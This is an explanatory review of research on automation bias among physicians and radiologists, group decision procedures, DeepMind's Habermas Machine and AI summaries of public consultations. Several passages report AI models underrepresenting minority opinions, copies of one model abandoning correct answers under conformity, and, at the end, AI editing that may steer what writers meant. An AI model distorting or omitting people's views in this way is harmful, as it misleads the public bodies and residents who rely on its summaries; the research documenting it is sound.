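How readily someone should accept advice also depends on how much harm would come from accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as applying a standard too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as applying one too strict. Staff tests usually contain few planted errors, and someone who catches them all scores 100%, which makes d′, the measure of discrimination, infinite. The paper's fix is to add 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so that three out of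 three becomes 3.5/4, or 87.5%. Even with this correction, a tester needs several such tests to estimate anyone's discrimination.

### Physicians who saw planted errors

Training in how AI fails might help people tell right advice from wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered writing prompts and evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half could see the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

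Physicians with the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with the flawed suggestions also got their first-choice diagnosis right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points.

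Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that the trial shows the effect of false information from any source. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Gaube and colleagues made such a comparison in a 2021 experiment, which Sánchez reviews. They gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

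The objection affects the choice of remedy, though the errors are still just as dangerous to patients. If doctors believe a mistaken colleague as readily as a mistaken AI, making them more suspicious of AI alone may only lead them to prefer the colleague. A second independent opinion guards against mistakes by either one.

The trial also can't show that the training failed. As Sánchez points out, everyone had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

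### How much of the agreement the AI caused

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some.

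When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. This 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and counting every match as automation bias would have made the effect look more than three times as large. Overall, the doctors were more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their top three when they saw the AI's suggestions (74.6% against 62.3%). At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

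Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one about 7% of the time, within the range of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

With numerical estimates, researchers can also measure how far people move:

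weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The experts in this study gave the AI almost as much weight as their own first estimates, whereas people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Equal weight is about right when the adviser is independent and as accurate as the person, so a weight near 0.5 is not a sign of bias unless the AI's estimates are clearly worse. Rosbach and colleagues, however, treat the experts' weighting as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen.

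### The mammogram experiment of 2023

The most dramatic figures on automation bias come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each mammogram a category of suspicion after seeing one they believed an AI had suggested.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
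| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong.

These numbers are a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital. The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI. They kept the first ten correct so that the radiologists would come to trust them, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than that of software in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the answers. The table also doesn't include how the radiologists did without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many answers the wrong suggestions changed.

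A 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, did include unaided reading, and it tested omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a hospital testing its staff should include cancers the software fails to mark, because a test with only false alarms would not reveal this problem.

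### When explanations help

An explanation gives a doctor something to check, which should improve her discrimination. But it can also just make the answer more persuasive.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favor of explanations. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with a bare diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but either of these differences could be due to chance.

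The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to catch the AI's errors. Their figures on wrong advice give this little support:

| Output | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63–80% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. They did better overall partly because they got better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it just gave an answer. They still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but the difference was not significant in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The experiment is good evidence for choosing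 step-by-step output over a ranked list, but weaker evidence that doctors use the reasoning to find mistakes.

Laypeople seem to treat an AI's explanations mainly as a reason to agree with it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with and without an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 images. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

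| | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, they improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Even then, they could do serious harm if the AI's few mistakes are mostly melanomas that it calls harmless.

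In the same project, 153 primary care physicians tried to name the skin disease in a photograph. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that their accuracy did not fall when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students were more likely to defer to wrong answers, which suggests that clinical experience protects against bad advice. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy could not fall much further, so the result may not hold for dermatologists or for easier cases.

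Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with a plain AI and 82.7% with one that gave explanations, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations didn't help them notice the bias. Berger and colleagues compared 16 sets of results with explanations and found no consistent change in how well people told right advice from wrong or in how willing they were to take advice.

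A hospital shouldn't count an AI's explanations as a safeguard until it has tested how doctors respond to them when the AI is wrong. Testing only correct answers, or measuring only overall accuracy, can't show whether doctors are checking the reasoning or are just more willing to agree.

### Showing when the AI may be wrong

Another way to help people tell right advice from wrong is to have the AI indicate which of its answers are doubtful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can be the better adviser if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

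Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time. One AI is 90% accurate but equally confident in every answer, so she does best by always following it and gets 90 cases out of 100 right. Another AI is 85% accurate but flags 20 of the 100 cases as uncertain, and those 20 include 12 of its 15 errors. If she follows it on the other 80, she gets 77 right. If she decides the flagged cases herself with her usual accuracy, she gets another 15 right, for a total of 92. If the flagged cases are hard for her too and her accuracy on them falls to 65%, the total drops to 90 and the second AI's advantage disappears. A hospital should therefore check how accurate its own doctors are on the cases the AI flags.

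Disagreement among several AIs can serve as a similar warning. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave individuals advice from panels of AIs in three tasks. Small panels improved accuracy more than a single AI did, but larger panels didn't improve it further. When most of the panel agreed, people relied on it too much. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. A group that receives an aggregate of several models should ask to see any dissent, because a pooled answer can look more certain than the separate answers it combines.

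### Evidence from working clinics

Experiments with planted errors show that doctors can be misled, but not how often this happens at work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. It took their history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report, which the specialist read for about 15 seconds.

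If specialists had copied these reports, their notes should have differed from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. Tao and colleagues tried to tell the two sets of notes apart with a classifier, but it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments.

This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the comparison could easily miss occasional deference to a wrong suggestion. If the chatbot usually suggested what the specialist would have written anyway, copying it would change the notes little overall. A stronger test would compare cases in which the chatbot was wrong with similar cases in which the specialist never saw its report.

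### Whether discussion corrects an AI's error

Most of this research tests people one at a time, but hospitals and ministries often decide in groups. Studies that directly compare how groups and individuals respond to the same wrong AI answer are hard to find, so much of what follows is inference.

The closest evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate in which one AI defended each statement, and chose again. Some then discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, so on average the discussion barely changed their accuracy.

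Voting reportedly produced the largest gains, but simple votes ended at 62.5%, almost the same as discussion. Votes weighted by each person's confidence reached 65.3%. The weighting made sense because people who were confident after the debate were right more often. A committee that has already read the arguments may therefore lose nothing by voting straight away.

What the AI shows the group may matter more. When a single AI argued for one statement, whether true or false, individuals' accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Individuals who saw arguments for both sides improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. These results suggest that a group should see the best case against an AI's answer before discussing it, although this experiment didn't test groups that saw only one side.

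Errors spread in panels of three copies of one language model. A lone judge with the correct answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with a wrong answer corrected it in only 17.7%. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up correct ones. Requiring the identical copies to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. People may behave differently, but these results are a reason for caution if a committee plans to adopt a conclusion that several copies of a model reached by deliberating.

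### What rank does to dissent

A junior doctor who thinks the AI is wrong may say nothing if her seniors have accepted its answer. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied two ways an AI might make it easier to disagree. They formed 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" member, and assigned the roles at random.

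In one arrangement, the AI regularly posted its own arguments against the majority view, which improved the atmosphere and members' satisfaction. In the other, the junior member could also privately send the AI an objection, which it would reword and post as its own. Junior members took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied.

The study examined how people experienced the discussion, so it doesn't show whether either method led to better decisions. The AI also didn't give the group a recommendation. But the second result should concern anyone who plans to protect dissenters by having an AI relay their views. The simpler method, in which the AI makes its own arguments against the majority, didn't have this drawback. A chair could use it even when the majority's view originally came from an AI.

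### Recording judgments before showing the aggregate

A group can also ask each member to write down an answer before anyone sees the aggregate or hears the most senior person's view. The evidence that this reduces automation bias comes from individuals, not groups. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to decide before or after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, both laypeople and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

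This seems to conflict with the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. Both results make sense if seeing the AI's answer first makes people more willing to accept it. That helps when the AI is usually right and the doctors are not, as in that trial, but hurts when the AI is wrong. Writing down their own answer first makes people more independent, so on its own it can lead them to reject correct advice more often.

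Recording judgments also lets a group combine them with a fixed rule. Suppose five doctors are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an AI is right 85% of the time, and all their errors are independent. For the second row of the table, suppose also that each doctor responds to the AI as the physicians in the dermatology study did, adopting 64% of its correct advice and 35% of its wrong advice.

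| Arrangement | AI is right | AI is wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five doctors vote without the AI | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Doctors see the AI's answer, then vote | 99% | 48% | 92% |
| Doctors record votes first, and the AI settles 3–2 splits | 98% | 63% | 93% |

The two arrangements that use the AI differ by only about a point overall, but by much more when the AI is wrong. Showing all five doctors the same bad advice nearly halves the accuracy of their vote, because it pushes them all toward the same mistake. These figures are inferred from how individuals behave, and real doctors who tend to miss some of the same things as the AI would do worse in every row.

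Recording also preserves the junior doctor's dissent, since she commits to it before she knows that no one else shares it. It doesn't make her anonymous, because in a team of four the others may be able to guess from a three-to-one count who disagreed. The chair should therefore ask for reasons on both sides instead of asking the dissenter to explain herself.

If members then change their answers after seeing the aggregate, the group should keep both versions. Once it knows the outcomes, it can calculate its own d′ and c from how often members moved toward right advice and how often toward wrong advice. A group with a low d′ and a high c, like the people in the ten datasets, would do better to let a fixed rule decide than to urge its members to trust the AI more.

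## Using AI to write a group's position in public policy

Suppose a city asks residents whether to close its center to cars, receives 1,000 written responses, and has an AI write a statement of the residents' position. As with other questions of value, no later outcome will show whether the statement is accurate.

The city can also check whether the text represents the residents' views faithfully, whether they endorse it, and whether the procedure behind it was fair. A text can pass one of these tests and fail another. Nearly every resident would endorse "the center should be pleasant and easy to reach", but that sentence leaves out the dispute about cars. An accurate account of the dispute might please neither side. A fair vote among five drafts can't help delivery drivers if all five leave them out.

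Deferring to the text means accepting it as an account of the residents' views. The council still has to decide whether to close the center.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The most thoroughly tested system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. The system works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept.

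A group of about five people takes a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and goes through these steps in about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
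4. A program runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show the group.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the winner becomes the initial group statement.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it, and the system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

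Suppose the simulated election has three candidate statements. Statement A would lower the voting age to 16 for all elections, B would keep it at 18, and C would lower it for local elections only.

| Members | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Two | A, then C, then B |
| Two | B, then C, then A |
| One | C, then A, then B |

C would come last if only first choices counted, but three of the five members prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B. C wins because the Habermas Machine's voting rule elects any draft that beats each of the others head to head. The rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

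The result depends on accurate predictions. If the reward model wrongly predicted that the fifth member would rank A first, A would win by three votes to two. The members rank only the statements they are shown, so they might never see C.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly recruited through a crowdsourcing site. In one experiment they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time.

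These mediators weren't professionals, and their statements were shorter (105 words on average, versus 126 for the AI's). Members still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of the AI's writing ability than of its fairness relative to a human mediator.

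Critiques improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the sample. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but the AI used them for only some of the statements. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority's side adds 40 points, so the rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions, but it did seem to rise when a human mediator had written the winning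 statement. This suggests the procedure may matter more than who writes the statement.

To see whether the AI favored the majority, the researchers turned each text into a list of numbers and measured where it fell between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. These results suggest that the statements' overall stance didn't favor the majority, but a statement halfway between the two sides could score well on this measure without including any of the minority's arguments.

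Two hundred people chosen to reflect the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the sessions didn't include the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may endorse a misinformed statement.

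### What has come since

No one appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators using a current model. In the team's follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the earlier results and what it would take to use the system in real policymaking.

When researchers in the 2024 study removed parts of the system to see which mattered most, they found that the simulated election was mainly responsible for the high endorsement. A small, dated reward model trained on people's actual rankings also performed better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model without that training. Today's models may have closed that gap, but if a department pastes responses into a chatbot and asks for the consensus, the chatbot writes a single draft without an election, so the 2024 results are little evidence of how well it would do.

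The follow-up also warns that the reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Their predicted rankings, which serve as their votes, would then misstate their preferences. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. In the voting-age example, the fifth member could have restored C by moving it back to first place in their ranking.

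The experiments tested groups of no more than five people, and the follow-up warns that a statement written to win the endorsement of thousands might be short and bland. It proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement of common ground at each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. People could inspect the statements at every level and see where a point was dropped.

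This could be hard on small minorities. Suppose that 80 of the city's 1,000 residents want an exemption for people who can't walk far. If the city assigns tables at random, about 43 of the 100 tables will have none of the 80, and another 38 will have only one. The exemption would start with only one supporter at most of the tables where anyone raised it, and it would have to survive two more rounds of merging.

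A city could instead publish several statements. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares rules for choosing a small set of participants' own opinions. Some of these rules include guarantees against erasing minority views. Roughly, a typical guarantee is that if the rule picks k statements for n people, any like-minded group of at least n/k people gets one. With ten statements for 1,000 residents, the threshold is 100, so the 80 could still go unrepresented. Publishing 13 statements would lower the threshold to 77, which would cover them.

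Most of these systems still need people to read and comment on drafts. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies the attention this requires as the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save residents time, but the city would have to check whether each representative accurately reflected its resident's views, as well as whether the final text reflected everyone's.

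### The case against optimizing for agreement

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the Habermas Machine finds agreement without deliberation. People deliberate partly to explore conflicting values, and they may finish with a clearer view of why they disagree. A council deciding about cars needs to know where the conflict lies, and a text written to win endorsement may obscure it. The machine's name may also mislead. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and never meant deliberation to be organized around reaching it.

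Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" can include an agreed account of a disagreement, such as "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y". Members may also endorse a statement because they think it is a fair record, even if they don't share every view in it. This is close to what deliberative theorists call meta-consensus, which *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes as a shared understanding of the debate and the considerations relevant to it. The reply shows that someone could build a system to map disagreement. But the researchers trained the system they tested to win endorsement, so we can't judge from its results how well it would map disagreement.

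Sætra's other main objection is that the members never answer one another. Each writes to a machine and reads its reply, without having to face a neighbor who would be worse off under the proposal. He thinks people develop respect and learn what lies behind an opponent's position through the friction of a real conversation. An earlier assessment, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), credits the critique rounds with moving people beyond their first reactions, but notes that the participants can't interact directly.

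The Habermas Machine's developers point out that privacy frees people to write what they think without worrying how others will react, but they accept that it does little to build trust or empathy. They consider it an open question whether a group needs trust and empathy to write a good proposal or to stand by it later. Their experiments can't answer that question, because people in the comparison groups could read one another's opinions but not reply to them. Nobody has shown that the machine does better than an ordinary conversation.

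AI can also help people talk to each other. The follow-up cites a study of Stanford's online deliberation platform, where an AI moderates live discussions. Participants rated those discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

Endorsing a statement also doesn't show that group members understood each other. Two residents could both accept "traffic should fall without harming local business" without either knowing what the other fears. Sætra points out that the study never measured whether members came to understand or respect the people they disagreed with. In reply, Tessler and colleagues cite surveys in which participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. But people are poor judges of how well they understand an opponent. A better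 test would be to have each member write out the other side's reasons and have people on that side grade the answer.

Critics also worry that people will trust a machine's text because it seems neutral. The outside raters in the 2024 study thought the AI's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion. Scottish officials who used an AI tool to sort consultation responses said it "takes away the bias", according to Think Digital Partners' *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (2025). The tool may remove an individual analyst's bias, but its designers still choose what the model is trained on, what it optimizes and how it combines views.

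Other people have the opposite reaction. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI was facilitating it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. The study didn't show anyone an AI-written statement, so good ones might win some of them over. But if skeptics stay away, a text can misrepresent the public even if it represents every participant perfectly.

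These objections are strongest when the AI's text replaces a discussion, and weaker when it summarizes written responses from people who were never going to meet. The main question then is whether the summary is faithful to the responses, which researchers have tested more directly.

### How well AI summaries cover minority views

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset called DeliberationBank to measure this. They asked 3,000 people in the US for written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

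Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on the question and then rated a summary on how well it reflected that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.

The researchers tested whether an AI could do this rating, since people are slow and expensive. They gave general-purpose models the same opinions and summaries and compared the scores. The correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4 on any measure, so the AI's scores accounted for at most about 16% of the variation in people's ratings. Even an ideal judge would fall short of a correlation of 1, because some of that variation is unpredictable. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the human ratings did better, at about 0.48.

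They used this trained judge to score summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a city choosing a tool would probably gain less from picking the best of these models than from checking what its chosen model leaves out.

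All the models represented minority opinions less well than others. The size of the gap depends on what counts as a minority, and the study used two definitions:

- **People who thought they were in the minority.** The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Only those who answered "yes" counted as a minority. The gap in representation was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.
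- **Opinions unlike the rest.** For all ten questions, software picked out the responses whose content differed most from the others. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 when the researchers picked the same number of responses at random.

A gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the five-point scale people used for their ratings. It is roughly as large as the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores.

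Neither definition is ideal. People can be wrong about how common their view is, and software that looks for unusual text will also flag off-topic responses, which a summary should leave out. The scores come from a judge that tracks human ratings only moderately well. But a gap that appears with both definitions and in every model is unlikely to be an accident, and it would be unwise to assume, without testing, that newer models have closed it.

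The study is less clear about whether the order of the responses matters. Its introduction lists sensitivity to input order among the findings, but the detailed test in its appendix doesn't support this. When two models summarized 500 and then 1,000 comments, comments near the start of the list were represented no better or worse than those near the end. That test could still miss summaries that change from one shuffle to the next. A city can easily check for this by shuffling its responses, running the tool again and comparing the two summaries.

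### Tools that governments already use

Governments mostly use AI to sort consultation responses by theme, a more modest job than the Habermas Machine's. The incentive is to save time and money. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reports that the UK government runs about 500 consultations a year, which take around 75,000 days to analyse. The government's own page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, puts the yearly cost at £20 million and says that its tool, Consult, was 400 times cheaper in initial testing.

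The best-documented test is Consult's first live use, on the Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The evaluation the government published in May 2025 (French, Ryall and colleagues' *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*) gives the tool an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that reviewers accepted with the share of the correct labels that the tool found. If the tool and the reviewers each assigned 100 labels, this score would mean that they agreed on 76. Reviewers left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections hardly altered the ranking of themes.

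That is a good result for identifying the most common themes. It is weaker evidence that the tool labelled individual responses correctly, because the reviewers were correcting its labels rather than choosing their own from the start. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds. Reviewers working that quickly may accept some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A stricter test would have a second team label a sample of responses without seeing the tool's output.

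A stable ranking can also hide an undercount of a small theme. If 400 people mention safety, 300 mention cost and 80 mention disabled access, the tool could miss 50 of those 80 and disabled access would still rank third, as long as fewer than 30 people raised the next theme. The council would see the right order but badly underestimate how many people had raised disabled access.

When DSIT, the UK department responsible for Consult, released the evaluation, it said it expected more testing before any decision on wider use. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* is a technical evaluation of a separate tool, which also relies on human oversight.

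Officials still have to choose a method, even when a tool is well tested. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a study in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analyzed 63 United Nations documents using four AI methods of text analysis. They found no technical criterion for deciding which one to use. The methods differ in speed, cost, depth and how closely people can supervise them, so officials have to decide what matters most for their question. They should decide before they see the results, or they could pick the method whose summary they like best.

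### A procedure for a public body

The city in the example could use AI to write up its 1,000 responses as follows.

**The city should keep the raw responses and link each claim in the summary to the responses behind it.** An official who reads "some residents worry about deliveries" can then find out who those residents were and what they wrote. The city should also publish the responses, with personal details removed, so that outsiders can compare them with the summary, as Geist did in Canada.

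The city should also count identical responses separately from the rest, because a campaign can send in hundreds of copies of one letter. People can exaggerate their views if they think it will move the result. Because residents choose whether to respond, a view that appears in 8% of responses isn't necessarily held by 8% of the city.

The city should let contributors correct the text by sending each of them the draft and asking, "Does this state your view accurately?" It should ask separately whether they agree with the text as a whole, because a resident who wants the exemption might answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The revision round in the Habermas Machine experiments suggests that this can work, since the minority's weight rose after members had written critiques.

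Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes a tool called Dembrane, which transcribes small-group conversations and produces an analysis while the participants are still in the room, so that they can challenge and correct it. For a written consultation, a two-week comment period would serve the same purpose. Many people won't reply, though, and the city shouldn't count their silence as approval.

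**Coverage of minority positions should be checked separately.** Suppose the city has people compare each response with the draft and record whether the draft states the response's main point. The first column below shows their results. The second shows what they would have found if the draft had omitted the exemption completely, and the third shows their results after the city revises the draft.

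| Responses whose main point is covered | First draft | If the exemption were left out | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 920 other responses | 874 (95%) | 874 (95%) | 874 (95%) |
| 80 asking for the exemption | 20 (25%) | 0 (0%) | 64 (80%) |
| **All 1,000** | **89.4%** | **87.4%** | **93.8%** |

The first draft covers 89% of responses but fails three-quarters of the 80 people who want the exemption. Leaving out all 80 would lower the average by only two more points, to 87%. The city would have accepted a text that did so if it had set a pass mark of 85%.

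The city should check all 80 responses that mention the exemption, plus a random sample of the rest. A random sample of 100 from all the responses would include only about eight that mention it, which is too few to measure how well the draft covers them.

The city first has to find out what positions people hold. The easiest way is to include a few multiple-choice questions in the consultation, so that people state their own positions before any AI reads their comments. These questions won't reveal a position that nobody at the city thought to ask about, so officials should also read a random sample of responses, and those that software flags as most unlike the others, before they see the AI's themes. The city should check coverage of groups of people, such as residents who wrote in another language, as well as coverage of opinions.

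An AI judge can suggest which responses the draft covers worst, so that people read those first. With correlations of 0.4 or less, it shouldn't decide whether the draft passes.

**An accountable body should choose among the options.** The final text should list each option with residents' reasons for it and the number who supported it, but shouldn't recommend one. The council could decide that the 80 residents' claim to reach the center outweighs a preference shared by hundreds of others. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, likewise want language models kept "at arm's length" from formal democratic decisions, but support using them to help citizens learn about issues and discuss them.

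When the council announces its decision, it should explain how it answered the main arguments on each side, including those it rejected. Residents who asked for the exemption can then see whether the council considered their reasons and know whom to hold responsible if it didn't.

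## Failures that come from the aggregator's own errors and objectives

Pooling protects a group from its members' mistakes but not from the aggregator's. Suppose 25 people each estimate how many beds a hospital will need, and their independent errors have a spread of 10 beds. Averaging divides that spread by the square root of 25, so the mean is typically off by 2.0 beds. If the model that combines the estimates also adds 3 beds to every answer, the typical error rises to √(2² + 3²), or 3.6. With 100 people it would be 3.2, and adding more people could never bring it below 3.

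If one of 25 members always guesses 3 beds too high, the mean rises by 0.12 of a bed, which does almost no harm. If the aggregator has the same bias, the group loses as much accuracy as if about 17 of its 25 members had not taken part. Running the same model ten times and averaging the results doesn't help, because every run adds the same 3 beds.

If the hospital later learns how many beds it needed, it can use its records to find the bias and subtract it. A written statement is harder to correct, because there is no number to subtract and often no outcome to compare it with.

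### Edits that change what people meant

A city might use AI to tidy up residents' comments before other residents read them, expecting the wording to change but not the opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this kind of editing leaves opinions unchanged. Nine language models from five model families received human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They were instructed to improve a social media post or turn an argument into one, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning.

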